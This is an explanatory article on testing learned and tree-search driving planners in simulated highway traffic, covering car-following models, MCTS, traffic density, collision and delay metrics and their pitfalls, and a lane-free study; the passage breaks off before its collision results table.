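# Comparing learned and search-based driving planners in simulated highway traffic: collisions, speed and delay as density rises

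## What happens in a simulated highway test of a driving planner?

In a self-driving car, one part of the software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby vehicles, with their positions and speeds. Another part, the planner, uses that list to choose the car's next manoeuvre or acceleration. Researchers usually test a planner first in a traffic simulator, a program that moves model cars along a model road, because on a public road a mistake can injure someone and no situation repeats exactly. The planner drives one or more of the model cars, and the researchers count collisions and measure speed and delay, the extra travel time compared with driving at the desired speed throughout.

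Much of this work compares learned planners, which choose actions using a trained neural network, with search-based planners, which simulate possible futures before each decision and pick the action with the best expected outcome. Older rule-based formulas often serve as the baseline. In many tests they also control the background traffic, meaning the cars not controlled by the planner under test. Researchers repeat the comparison at several traffic densities because almost any planner does well on a nearly empty road.

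### One simulated second

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026) simulates a straight road 500 metres long and 10.2 metres wide. Cars enter at one end at a set hourly rate and leave at the other. The road has no lanes, so a car can drive anywhere across its width. Every car runs its own copy of the planner, and the simulation advances in quarter-second steps, with each car making a decision at every step.

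At the start of a round the planner reads the positions and speeds of its own car and its neighbours, usually as exact values that no real sensor would deliver. It picks one of 15 actions, each of which pairs a forward acceleration (−5, −2, 0, 2 or 5 m/s²) with a sideways one (−1, 0 or 1 m/s²). The simulator then moves every vehicle. With a time step Δt, the update for a car at position x with speed v and acceleration a is

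new speed = v + a·Δt

new position = x + v·Δt + ½·a·Δt²

*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) describes the usual order of steps in each round: the program computes all accelerations, then lane changes, then new positions, and finally lets vehicles in and out at the ends of the road and logs the results. The round ends with a check for overlapping vehicles, and any overlap counts as a collision.

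Suppose a car at 30 m/s is 20 metres behind another that holds a steady 25 m/s. If the planner chooses −2 m/s² in all four rounds of the next second, its car covers 29 metres while the one ahead covers 25, and the gap shrinks to 16 metres. Full braking at −5 m/s² would have left a gap of 17.5 metres, and not braking would have left 15. A second of full braking therefore leaves the gap only 2.5 metres longer than not braking does, so a planner has to act well before the gap closes.

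The time between a planner's decisions differs from test to test. The planner in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* (Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2019), an early combination of search and learning for highway driving, makes a decision every 0.75 seconds. In highway-env, a small simulator that many studies of learned planners use, the default is one decision per second, with 15 simulation steps per decision. At 30 m/s, a car travels 22.5 metres between decisions in the 2019 test and 30 metres in highway-env.

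Peridis and colleagues used a lane-free extension of SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source program that simulates individual vehicles on networks as large as a city. SUMO uses formulas for how vehicles follow one another, change lanes and behave at junctions. The highway-env simulator, documented by the Farama Foundation, models a short task in which the tested car has 40 seconds to drive fast without a collision on a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles.

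### Planners that follow rules

The standard rule for following the car ahead is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set it out to reproduce traffic jams they had observed on German freeways. It gives a car's acceleration as

acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (d / s)² ]

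where v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, a its maximum acceleration, s the actual gap to the car ahead and d the desired gap. The first two terms describe an open road: the car accelerates at nearly a from low speed, and ever more weakly as it approaches v₀. The last term is the brake. It grows with the square of the ratio between the desired and the actual gap, so it hardly matters at long distances and dominates at short ones. The desired gap itself depends on the situation:

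d = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

Here s₀ is the distance kept at a standstill and T the desired time gap, so that v·T is the distance the car covers in T seconds. Δv is the speed at which the car closes in on the one ahead, and b is a comfortable rate of braking. Different drivers are the same formula with different numbers. Kesting and colleagues suggest these:

| | Normal | Timid | Aggressive | Truck |
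|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (km/h) | 120 | 100 | 140 | 85 |
| Desired time gap T (s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Standstill gap s₀ (m) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Comfortable braking b (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

A normal driver travelling at 25 m/s, 50 metres behind a car at the same speed, has a desired gap of 2 + 37.5 = 39.5 metres. The formula gives an acceleration of about 0.1 m/s², so the speed stays nearly constant. If the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s instead, the closing-speed term adds 37 metres to the desired gap, and the driver brakes at 2.4 m/s².

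That term also keeps IDM cars from crashing. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle, its braking depends on whether the rate needed to stop in time is above or below the comfortable rate b. If the needed rate is below b, the car brakes more gently than needed at first and harder later. If it is above b, the car brakes harder than needed until the situation is under control. Treiber and colleagues show that the braking tends towards b in both cases, and they describe the model as collision-free.

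The guarantee has limits. Kesting and colleagues put the usual time step for the IDM at 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and its rough limit of numerical stability at half the desired time gap. Hoel and colleagues use a 0.75-second step, which is exactly at that limit for a normal driver with a desired gap of 1.5 seconds and above it for an aggressive driver. Kesting and colleagues also warn that such traffic models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions. Simulated crashes still occur when a model is unstable or vehicles have no room left to stop, but in their view these crashes do not explain or predict real ones.

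A companion rule, MOBIL, decides on lane changes. (The name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes".) It asks the IDM what every affected car would do before and after the change, and applies two tests. The safety test forbids a change that would force the new follower to brake harder than a set limit, typically about 4 m/s². The incentive test requires that

own gain + p · (gain of the new follower + gain of the old follower) > threshold

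where each gain is a change in acceleration. The politeness factor p sets how much the other drivers count. At p = 0 the driver looks only to its own advantage, while at p = 1 it weighs the others' acceleration as heavily as its own. The incentive test also protects the car that changes lane, as *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) notes, since a tight gap or a slow leader in the new lane turns the driver's own gain into a loss. Background vehicles in highway-env follow both rules, according to the Farama Foundation. So did those of Hoel and colleagues, who cut politeness to between 0 and 0.1 so that slow drivers would not always clear the way. That made the task harder for the planner.

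### Planners that learn

A neural network replaces the formula with a learned function. Peridis and colleagues built a network that takes 62 numbers as input. Six describe the car itself, and seven describe each of up to eight neighbours within 50 metres, the four nearest ahead and the four nearest behind. The network outputs a probability for each of the 15 actions. When it drives alone, the car takes the most probable action.

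Peridis and colleagues trained their network to produce the probabilities by imitation. They recorded what a search-based planner chose in many simulated situations and fitted the network to those choices. The other common method is reinforcement learning, in which the network improves from rewards it collects in simulated driving. Hoel and colleagues combined the two methods by training a network to predict both the actions that a search favoured and the total reward that followed. The search in turn used the network as it improved.

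A learned planner does most of its computing during training, so each decision on the road needs only one pass through the network. It does not check the likely consequences of an action before choosing it, so it depends on how well its training covered the situation.

### Planners that search

A search-based planner does check the consequences of actions, but the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. With 15 actions per step, there are 225 sequences over two steps, 3,375 over three and more than 11 million over six. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) therefore checks only a sample. It grows a tree whose root is the present situation and whose branches are actions, and it mostly explores the branches that have gone well so far. Each pass through the tree is called an iteration and has four phases.

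1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the most promising action at each branching point until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds a new situation to the tree, one action further on.
3. Simulation. From there it plays the traffic forward for a few steps, often with random actions, and scores the outcome. In the test by Peridis and colleagues this "rollout" runs to a depth of at most six steps, or 1.5 seconds. A collision ends it with a penalty, which is larger the sooner the collision comes. Otherwise the score rewards a speed close to the desired one, and in either case it takes account of the distances to other cars.
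4. Backpropagation. The program passes the score back up the path it took and updates the average score and the visit count of every action on the way.

When the planner runs out of iterations, the car carries out the best action at the root of the search tree. The planner uses the rest of the tree only to evaluate that action. A quarter of a second later, it starts again from the new situation.

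"Most promising" in the selection phase has an exact meaning. The usual rule, UCT (upper confidence bound for trees), gives each action the score

Q + C · √( ln N / n )

and follows the highest. Q is the action's average result so far, n the number of times the search has tried it, and N the number of visits to the situation as a whole. The second term is a bonus for neglected actions, and the constant C sets its weight. Suppose that after 100 visits braking has an average of 0.6 from 80 tries, and moving left an average of 0.5 from 5 tries. With C = 0.5, braking scores 0.72 and moving left 0.98. The search tries moving left again, because five samples are too few to write it off.

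At the start the averages are worthless, and plain MCTS spends many iterations on actions that a trained network could have dismissed at a glance. Network-guided MCTS therefore adds the network's probability P for the action to the score. In the version that Peridis and colleagues use, the score becomes

Q + C · √( ln N / n ) + K · P / (n + 1)

where K is a second constant. An untried action to which the network gives a probability of 0.6 gets an extra 0.6·K. After nine tries the extra is down to 0.06·K, and the search's own results have largely taken over. The formula of Hoel and colleagues, which follows the Go program AlphaGo Zero, gives the network more power:

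Q / Qmax + c · P · √( N + 1 ) / (n + 1)

Qmax only rescales the averages, and c is again a constant. P multiplies the whole bonus, so an action to which the network gives a probability near zero starts with almost no bonus. The bonus grows with the number of visits to the situation, so the search will eventually try the action, but that can take a very large number of iterations. In the first formula, the UCT bonus does not depend on the network and brings such an action back much sooner. The second formula therefore saves more effort when the network is good, but makes its mistakes harder to overrule. Hoel and colleagues also dropped the rollout from their guided search and used the network to estimate the value of each new situation directly.

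A search-based planner must forecast what the other cars will do. Peridis and colleagues assume that neighbouring cars keep their present speed. If one brakes at 5 m/s², after 1.5 seconds it will be 5.6 metres behind its predicted position, which is more than the length of a car. Hoel and colleagues forecast with the IDM and MOBIL, the same rules that control their simulated background traffic, and estimate each driver's parameters from the car's recent movements. This forecast is far better, but a planner on a real road could not have the other drivers' formulas. The rollouts in their unguided search could reach 20 steps, or 15 seconds, ahead.

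### Flow, density and the capacity of a road

Three quantities describe how full a road is. Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour, density is the number of vehicles on a kilometre of road or lane, and speed is their average speed. One identity connects them, as in the University of Idaho's *Speed-Flow-Density Relationship*:

flow = density × speed

A lane with 28 cars per kilometre at an average of 86 km/h has a flow of 28 × 86, or about 2,400 cars per hour. Flow is zero on an empty road and zero again in a complete jam, where density is high and nothing moves. It peaks at a density between these two, and this maximum is the road's capacity. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference, gives a capacity of 2,250 to 2,400 passenger cars per hour per lane for ordinary freeway sections, depending on the speed that drivers choose when the road is clear. The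 Texas Department of Transportation's guidance page *3.2.8 Validation* reproduces these values.

Traffic changes unevenly as it approaches capacity. The figures below, converted to kilometres, come from *Chapter 4 HCM Basic Freeway Segments*, which sets out the Highway Capacity Manual's method. They apply to a freeway where undisturbed cars travel at 121 km/h.

| Density (cars per km per lane) | Speed (km/h) | Flow (cars per hour per lane) |
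|---|---|---|
| 7 | 121 | 825 |
| 11 | 119 | 1,330 |
| 16 | 110 | 1,775 |
| 22 | 98 | 2,130 |
| 28 | 86 | 2,400 |

Up to about half of capacity, extra cars barely reduce speed. After that, each further car slows the rest because drivers keep a gap to the car ahead, and the last step in the table adds 29 per cent to the density but only 13 per cent to the flow. At 28 cars per kilometre, each car has about 36 metres of lane, which leaves a gap of 31 metres behind a five-metre car. An IDM driver who keeps two metres plus 1.5 seconds can go no faster than about 69 km/h in that space. Real drivers at capacity evidently accept shorter gaps. Capacity in a simulator therefore results from the chosen parameters, and Kesting and colleagues name the desired time gap as the most important.

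Near capacity, traffic also becomes unstable. One car changes lane, the car behind it brakes to restore its distance, the next brakes a little harder, and a car further back stops. This stop-and-go wave travels backwards along the road at about 15 km/h. Once traffic has broken down, the flow the road can carry typically drops by around 20 per cent, according to Treiber and colleagues.

Researchers can set the level of traffic by fixing the inflow on an open road, as Peridis and colleagues did, or by fixing the density, using a closed ring or a set number of cars on a short stretch. With a fixed inflow, density depends on how fast the cars move away. The same flow can occur in fast, sparse traffic and in slow, dense traffic, so the inflow alone does not determine the density. Density also affects how much of the nearby traffic a planner can take into account. On a three-lane road at 28 cars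 per kilometre per lane, the next 50 metres hold about four cars, the most that the network of Peridis and colleagues can take as input. At higher densities, its input leaves out some of the cars within range.

### What a seed fixes

In simulated traffic, chance determines when the next car enters, what speed its driver prefers and how steadily the driver holds that speed. A computer generates this randomness by turning a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. SUMO's *Randomness* gives the program's default seed as 23423, so anyone who leaves the setting alone gets the same traffic every time. According to *--seed and --random*, an exchange on SUMO's user mailing list, a different seed changes the drivers' speeds and, if the researcher has defined the inflow as a probability, also how many cars enter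 and when. Network training and the random rollouts of a tree search also involve chance, and each can have its own seed.

Two planners tested with the same random seed can start in identical traffic. Hoel and colleagues, for example, tested all their planners on the same 100 randomly generated starting situations. But once the planners make different decisions, the other cars react to different neighbours. A change in the number or order of random draws is also enough to make the traffic diverge, as the developer Jakob Erdmann explained when Mirchevska (2020) asked on the SUMO list why vehicles behaved differently although she had fixed their starting positions and speeds. SUMO limits this effect, but doesn't remove it, by using separate random number generators for separate parts of the simulation.

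## How are collisions, speed and delay measured?

A simulation run records every vehicle's position and speed at every time step, and researchers summarise that record with a few metrics. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts 95 different metrics in the studies it covers. Studies also use the same name for different metrics, so a "collision rate" of 5 per cent means little without its definition.

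### What counts as a collision

By default, the simulator SUMO registers a collision whenever the gap between two vehicles on the same stretch of road falls below a set minimum, normally 2.5 metres, according to *Safety*, a page of its manual. A car that stops 2 metres behind a queue is therefore recorded as having collided. The rule exists to expose faults in SUMO's own car-following model, which should never let the gap get that small. To count only physical contact, researchers have to set the minimum to zero.

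A plain count of collisions also does not distinguish a tap from a high-speed crash. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) therefore adds a measure of severity, the car's change in velocity during the impact. If two cars of equal mass collide and stick together, each car's velocity changes by half the closing speed. The change is 1 m/s if one car runs into another while going 2 m/s faster, and 10 m/s if it is going 20 m/s faster.

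### Five ways to divide the count

In their lane-free test, Peridis and colleagues report the total number of collisions in a simulated hour. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) divides the number of vehicles that collided at least once by the number that departed. *SUMMIT* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2020), which presents a simulator of crowded city traffic, reports collisions per time step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of episodes without a collision. Collisions can also be divided by the distance driven, in vehicle-kilometres.

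A hypothetical test shows how much the choice of measure matters. In each one-minute episode, 20 cars circle a ring road, all driven by the same planner. Each planner runs for 60 episodes, or one simulated hour, with a time step of 0.1 seconds, and cars keep driving after a crash. Planner A averages 15 m/s and has 12 collisions, each between two cars and each in a different episode. Planner B averages 30 m/s and has 18 collisions, two in each of nine episodes, when three cars collide in a chain.

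| | Planner A | Planner B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per simulated hour | 12 | 18 | A |
| Share of vehicles that collided | 2.0% | 2.25% | A |
| Collisions per 1,000 time steps | 0.33 | 0.50 | A |
| Episodes without a collision | 80% | 85% | B |
| Collisions per 1,000 vehicle-km | 11.1 | 8.3 | B |

Planner B has fewer collisions per kilometre because its cars cover 2,160 kilometres in the time that A's cover 1,080. It also has a smaller share of episodes with a collision, because a chain of crashes within one episode counts only once. Distance is usually the best divisor for comparing safety, since the purpose of driving is to cover distance and a planner shouldn't score better by standing still. However, cars encounter each other more often per kilometre in dense traffic, so rates per kilometre are comparable only at similar densities.

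The same reversal occurs in published results. Luo and colleagues tested a simple planner that tries out a few possible futures ("Roll-out") and a collision-avoidance rule called GAMMA. Roll-out had fewer collisions per step than GAMMA (0.00095 against 0.002) but more per kilometre (about 1.4 against 1.1), because it drove at 2.1 m/s while GAMMA drove at 5.53 m/s. The per-kilometre figures assume that a step lasts a third of a second, the interval at which their main planner made decisions. That planner, a full tree search, had the fewest collisions by either measure.

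*DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a study of learned planners in simulated city streets, reports a more extreme case. During training, the planner TIRL-SAC collided in 8 per cent of episodes and the planner Revolve-auto in 93 per cent. But TIRL-SAC moved only 14 metres per episode, compared with 1,284 for Revolve-auto. The study reports 131 collisions per kilometre for TIRL-SAC and 0.8 for Revolve-auto.

A rate per kilometre also depends on the averaging method. Dividing TIRL-SAC's average collision rate by its average distance gives only about 6 collisions per kilometre, not 131. The gap may arise because the researchers computed a rate for each episode and then averaged the rates. With that method, a car that crashes after one metre contributes 1,000 collisions per kilometre, and a few such episodes dominate the average. Dividing total collisions by total distance avoids this problem.

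Collision counts per hour have a different weakness when traffic levels vary, because the total distance driven per hour varies too. On an open road, this distance is the flow multiplied by the length of the road. On the 500-metre road of Peridis and colleagues, it is 2,700 vehicle-kilometres per hour at the lowest flow and 6,000 at the highest, if every car gets in. The hourly collision count would therefore more than double even if the risk per kilometre stayed the same.

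Collision rates per vehicle don't account for how far each vehicle drove, and they count a two-car crash twice. One of the lowest rates Fan found with 7,897 vehicles was 0.595 per cent, or about 47 vehicles. That could be about 23 two-car crashes, or fewer pile-ups.

The share of episodes that end in success or collision depends on how long the episodes last. Episodes in the study by Yan and colleagues last up to 40 seconds. A planner that succeeds in 95 per cent of them would succeed in about 93 per cent of 60-second episodes if its risk of failure per second stayed the same. Success rates from studies with different episode lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

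### What happens after a crash

The simulator also needs a rule for handling crashed vehicles, and that rule affects every later count. In the highway test of Yan and colleagues, a collision ends the episode. This keeps episodes independent, but it caps the count at one collision per episode and ignores timing, so a planner that crashes after 5 seconds scores the same as one that crashes after 35.

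If a run continues after a collision, SUMO offers four rules for handling it. The default, "teleport", moves the rear vehicle to the next section of its route, or removes it if it is already on the last section. On a highway modelled as a single section, the rear car is therefore removed and the front car drives on normally. At 28 cars per kilometre of lane, this widens the gap in front of the next car back from 31 metres to 67. A planner that frequently crashes therefore thins out its own traffic, which makes the rest of its test easier.

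The "remove" rule takes out both vehicles, which thins the traffic further. Under "warn" and "none", the cars stay on the road and keep driving. This preserves the traffic density, but two overlapping cars can trigger the same warning repeatedly, so counting warnings rather than separate crashes can greatly inflate the total. In a 2021 exchange on Eclipse's SUMO mailing list, a user planned to move crashed vehicles by hand to stop the warnings.

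SUMO can also hold the crashed vehicles in place for a set time before it removes or teleports them. A reply in the same exchange recommends this as the most realistic option. The stopped vehicles block a lane, as they would in a real crash, and the cars behind have to stop or swerve. Some of those cars may crash too, so one error can produce several collisions. Reporting first crashes separately from those that follow shows how much of the total comes from these later crashes.

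By default, SUMO also teleports a vehicle that has stood still for 300 seconds at the head of a queue. This may relieve a jam that a planner caused at a junction or the end of a ramp, and the researcher has to check the log for teleports to notice it.

### Delay and the speed of entry

For a single trip, the formula is

delay = actual travel time − distance / desired speed

A car that wants to drive at 30 m/s but averages 28 takes 17.9 seconds for 500 metres instead of 16.7, a delay of 1.2 seconds. SUMO's "time loss" follows the same idea. In the sumo-user mailing list's *The difference between Waiting time and Time loss* (2017), a reply defines it as the duration of the trip minus the shortest duration possible at the vehicle's maximum allowed speed, with no other traffic. When Reddy, in *Regarding Time Loss in Tripinfo* (2019), asked for the formula, the developer Michael Behrisch explained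 that the program adds up a small loss at every time step:

loss in one step = step length × (1 − v / v_max)

Here v is the current speed and v_max is the highest speed that the road, the vehicle and the driver's preference allow. A car at half its maximum speed loses half a second every second. Summed over the trip, this lost time equals the total from the first formula with v_max as the desired speed. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) warns that simulation programs and the *Highway Capacity Manual* define delay differently.

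Cars that enter the road below their desired speed have a delay before they meet any traffic. If a car enters at speed v and accelerates steadily at a to its desired speed v₀, it loses

(v₀ − v)² / (2 · a · v₀)

seconds on an empty road. The cars of Peridis and colleagues all enter at 25 m/s and want to drive at between 25 and 35. One that wants 35 and accelerates at 2 m/s² loses 0.7 seconds in this way, a large part of the delay one can expect on 500 metres. With SUMO's default settings, vehicles enter at a standstill, and a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² to 30 m/s loses 7.5 seconds.

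This loss doesn't grow with distance, so it matters most on short roads. Counting it also favours planners that accelerate hard on entry, however they drive in traffic afterwards. To exclude it, researchers can start timing a few hundred metres down the road, or subtract the same planner's delay when driving alone.

### Cars that never get in

A researcher who requests 6,000 cars per hour may get fewer, because SUMO adds a vehicle only if there is room for it at a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. Otherwise the vehicle waits in a queue outside the simulated road, and SUMO tries to add it again at later steps.

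Delay measured on the road excludes the time vehicles spend waiting to enter it. SUMO's *TripInfo* lists this wait separately, as "departDelay", and by default covers only vehicles that have finished their trips. It omits cars still driving when the run stops, and also those still waiting to enter unless the researcher turns on a further option, according to the sumo-user mailing list's *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues* (2022). The reply there suggests adding the wait to the time loss. Another setting discards vehicles that have waited too long, so they no longer appear even in the queue.

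Suppose a planner keeps such long gaps near the entrance that only 5,000 of the 6,000 cars get in during an hour, leaving 1,000 waiting. The last car to enter has waited ten minutes, and the cars that got in have waited five minutes on average. The delay on a 500-metre road may be one or two seconds, so a researcher who reports only that delay misses nearly all of the lost time.

This also skews the collision comparison. This planner has driven in traffic of 5,000 cars per hour, but the results table lists it under 6,000. A rival that admits every car drives in heavier traffic and may have more collisions as a result. Tables should therefore report both the flow demanded and the flow that entered. Peridis and colleagues report the demanded flow.

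The simulator can limit traffic flow however good the planner is. At SUMO's default time step of one second, cars can usually enter at the same point only every two seconds. That allows 1,800 cars per hour per lane, while a real lane can carry 2,250 or more. A shorter time step raises the limit, as do settings that vary where on the road new cars appear.

The Texas Department of Transportation's guidance, *Unmet Demand*, warns that simulators do not track vehicles that can't enter the modelled road, which can make the results inaccurate. It advises extending the road until the whole queue fits on it, and the simulated period until the congestion has cleared. If some vehicles still can't enter, it recommends reporting their delay separately.

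The manual page *Statistical Simulation Results* describes the same division in Aimsun, a commercial simulator. Aimsun excludes time in the entry queue from its delay figures and separately reports the inflow and the number of vehicles still waiting. Its average waiting time covers only vehicles that have completed their trips, so the 1,000 cars in the example would not affect it.

### Why a planner that crashes can look fast

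Average speed is also biased when crashes end an episode, because the slower driving that would have followed is never counted. In a 60-second test, for example, the road might be clear for the first 10 seconds, so that any car can drive at 30 m/s, before slower traffic forces it down to 22 m/s. A careful planner slows down in time in all ten of its episodes and averages 23.3 m/s. A reckless planner brakes in time in only two of its ten episodes. In the other eight it hits the car ahead after 10 seconds, so those episodes average 30 m/s.

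The reckless planner never drove faster than the careful one at any moment when both were on the road. Yet its average is higher, because its crashes cut off the slow part of the test. How much higher depends on the method:

| How the average is taken | Careful (m/s) | Reckless (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten episode averages | 23.3 | 28.7 |
| Total distance divided by total time | 23.3 | 26.0 |
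| Finished episodes only | 23.3 | 23.3 |

This is survivor bias. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a study of language models in highway driving, uses the method in the first row, which averages over all episodes, including those that ended in a crash.

*LA-RL* (2025) tests a learned planner that combines a small language model with a controller designed to keep safe distances. It was tested on three lanes in highway-env, with one hundred 60-second episodes at each of three densities. At the lowest density, LA-RL averaged 22.4 m/s and finished all 100 episodes. A standard learned planner called DQN (CNN) averaged 26.1 m/s but finished only four. The study marks speeds like DQN (CNN)'s with an asterisk as less meaningful.

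In the same table, DQN (CNN) covered an average of 558 metres per episode, which takes only about 21 seconds at its average speed, while LA-RL covered 1,322 metres. Dividing these distances by the full 60 seconds gives 9 m/s for DQN (CNN) and 22 m/s for LA-RL. This calculation treats a crashed car as standing still until the end of the episode, which removes DQN (CNN)'s speed advantage. However, it mixes safety and speed, so a slow planner that never crashes can get the same figure as a fast one that crashes halfway through.

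Yan and colleagues report collisions and speed separately, plotting the collision-free share against the average speed so that the best planners appear in the upper right corner. A planner that is both safer and faster than another is better. If one is safer and the other is faster, the reader has to weigh the extra speed against the extra collisions.

Researchers can also compare speeds only on episodes that every planner finished. All planners then face the same traffic for the same length of time. But this excludes every episode in which any planner crashed, and those tend to be the difficult ones. In the low-density test of *LA-RL*, at most four of 100 episodes would remain. Adding one planner that crashes often can therefore change the reported speeds of all the others.

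### Near misses

When no planner crashes, the collision count cannot separate them. Near-miss measures use the rest of the record. The best known is time to collision, the time until impact if both cars keep their present speeds:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car at 30 m/s that is 20 metres behind another at 25 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. This value can be calculated at every moment when one car is closing in on another, so a run without a crash can still produce thousands of measurements. SUMO can also record the time gap between cars and how hard they brake. For each lane change, it can log both the actual gap and the gap needed for a safe change.

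No single measure covers every danger. A car following 3 metres behind another at the same speed has no defined time to collision, because the gap isn't closing, but even light braking by the car ahead could cause a crash. The time gap does show this danger, since it is only 0.1 seconds at 30 m/s. Two situations with the same time to collision can also require very different braking. At 4 seconds, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s needs to brake at only 0.6 m/s² to avoid a crash, while a car 80 metres behind and closing at 20 m/s needs to brake at 2.5 m/s².

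A near-miss measure can stand in for collisions only if it ranks planners as collisions do. Researchers can check this in a simulator, by running the same planners in traffic difficult enough to make some of them crash. The results of *LA-RL* allow such a check for a time-to-collision score in which higher values are meant to be safer:

| Planner and density | Time-to-collision score | Episodes finished |
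|---|---|---|
| DQN (CNN), low | 1.0 | 4% |
| SO-DM, low | 7.2 | 32% |
| LA-RL, low | 2.5 | 100% |
| SO-DM, medium | 2.3 | 3% |
| LA-RL, medium | 3.2 | 98% |

At low density, the score identifies the worst planner, but it also ranks SO-DM, an older planning system that failed in two out of three episodes, far above LA-RL, which never failed. At medium density, LA-RL scores higher. According to the study, SO-DM did better at low density because it mostly followed other cars cautiously until it failed. It failed when it braked too late or when its optimiser found no permissible solution, and a few such moments can have little effect on an average taken over hours of cautious following.

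The share of time spent below a critical time to collision, such as 2 seconds, would be more sensitive to those moments than an average is, but it would still depend on the value chosen. Planners trained to keep the time to collision high have an advantage on any such measure. These include LA-RL, whose training reward has time-to-collision terms.

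## What did a test of tree search at three traffic flows find?

The lane-free test by Peridis and colleagues varies the amount of traffic and the search budget, and compares a search-based planner with a network that learned from that planner. *Deep Learning-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, 2024) describes the same experiments at greater length.

Each run simulates one hour on the 500-metre road, with a demanded flow of 5,400, 9,400 or 12,000 cars per hour. All cars are 3.5 metres long and 1.6 metres wide, and within a run they all use the same planner. There are four planners:

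- Plain MCTS searches with information about the cars ahead only.
- MCTS with nudging also takes account of the cars behind.
- Network-guided MCTS adds the network's probabilities to the search with nudging.
- The network alone takes its most probable action without any search.

The researchers gave the three searches 30, 50, 100, 200, 500, 750 or 1,000 iterations per decision and ran every combination with five seeds. These runs and 15 runs of the network alone totaled 330 simulated hours.

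### Traffic without lanes

*Lane-free Artificial-Fluid Concept for Vehicular Traffic* (Papageorgiou, Mountakis and colleagues, 2019) proposed removing lanes in a future where all cars drive themselves and exchange data. Lanes make driving easier for people, because a driver who stays in lane mainly has to watch the car ahead. But they leave roughly half the road's width empty, since a lane on a German motorway is 3.5 to 3.75 metres wide and a medium-sized car is about 1.8 metres wide. Without lanes, cars can drive closer side by side and overtake by drifting sideways.

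The proposal's other element is nudging, in which a car reacts to faster cars behind it. Human drivers respond almost entirely to what is ahead. In the rule-based model of Papageorgiou and colleagues, slower cars ahead exert a repelling force on each car and faster cars behind exert a matching push, both along the line between the two cars' centres. If two trucks drive side by side, a faster car behind pushes them apart and passes between them.

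The researchers tried this on a simulated ring road one kilometre long and 10.2 metres wide, the same width as in the later test. Even without nudging, the cars reached much higher flows than a conventional three-lane motorway usually carries, and nudging raised the flows further. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, nudging also made the flow more stable.

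A width of 10.2 metres would barely fit three ordinary lanes, according to Papageorgiou and colleagues, so the demanded flows can be divided by three and compared with the *Highway Capacity Manual*'s 2,250 to 2,400 cars per hour for an ordinary lane. The densities below are the demanded flow divided by the average speed under network-guided MCTS.

| Demanded flow (cars per hour) | Flow per lane-width | Share of ordinary lane capacity | Density (cars per km of road) |
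|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 | 1,800 | 75–80% | 52 |
| 9,400 | 3,133 | 131–139% | 93 |
| 12,000 | 4,000 | 167–178% | 121 |

The lowest flow, which Peridis and colleagues call "low traffic", would be a busy motorway on three ordinary lanes. The two higher flows exceed what human drivers achieve on a road this wide. At 12,000 cars per hour, each car has about 25 metres of lane. That leaves 21 metres to the next car, or 0.8 seconds at 27.5 m/s, about half the time gap of a normal IDM driver. The simulated cars are small and there are no trucks, which leaves more room between vehicles.

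### What the search tries to achieve

The search scores each simulated future with one of two formulas:

without a collision: score = w₁·F + w₂ / ( |v − v₀| + 1 )

with a collision at step n: score = w₁·F − w₃·10 / n

Here v is the car's speed at the end of the simulated future, v₀ is its desired speed, and the three w's are weights. The speed term equals its full weight at the desired speed, half that weight when the car is 1 m/s off, and a fifth when it is 4 m/s off. The collision penalty is 10 times its weight if the crash comes at the first step and 1.7 times if it comes at the sixth, the last step the search simulates. Peridis and colleagues penalize later crashes less because they reason that these are less likely to happen in practice.

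The remaining term, F, is zero when all neighbours are at a proper distance and negative when some are too close. It comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Reward Function Design for Autonomous Driving in Lane-Free Traffic* (Karalakou, Troullinos and colleagues, 2023), which measures the danger from each neighbour with two elliptical zones. The inner zone depends only on distance. The outer one stretches as the difference in speed grows, so it gives an earlier warning of a fast approach.

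The search needs this warning because it looks only 1.5 seconds ahead. In that time, a car driving straight that begins accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² moves 1.1 metres sideways, less than its own width, so the search cannot simulate a complete sidestep around another car. If a car is closing on another at 10 m/s, the search finds the collision only once the gap is below about 15 metres, unless one of the simulated actions speeds the car up.

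This planner needs no separate rule for nudging. When F includes the cars behind, a fast car approaching from the rear lowers the score, and the search finds that moving aside raises it again.

Every car in a run gives way like this, and every car benefits when others do. When Karalakou and colleagues trained a single learned car among rule-based ones, they switched nudging off in the other cars. Otherwise, those cars would have moved aside at every attempt to overtake, and the learner would have become very aggressive. The results of Peridis and colleagues apply to a road on which all cars cooperate, and a planner that did well there might do worse among drivers who don't make way.

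### Collisions

The table gives the average number of collisions in a simulated hour. "Nudging" stands for MCTS with nudging and "guided" for network-guided MCTS.

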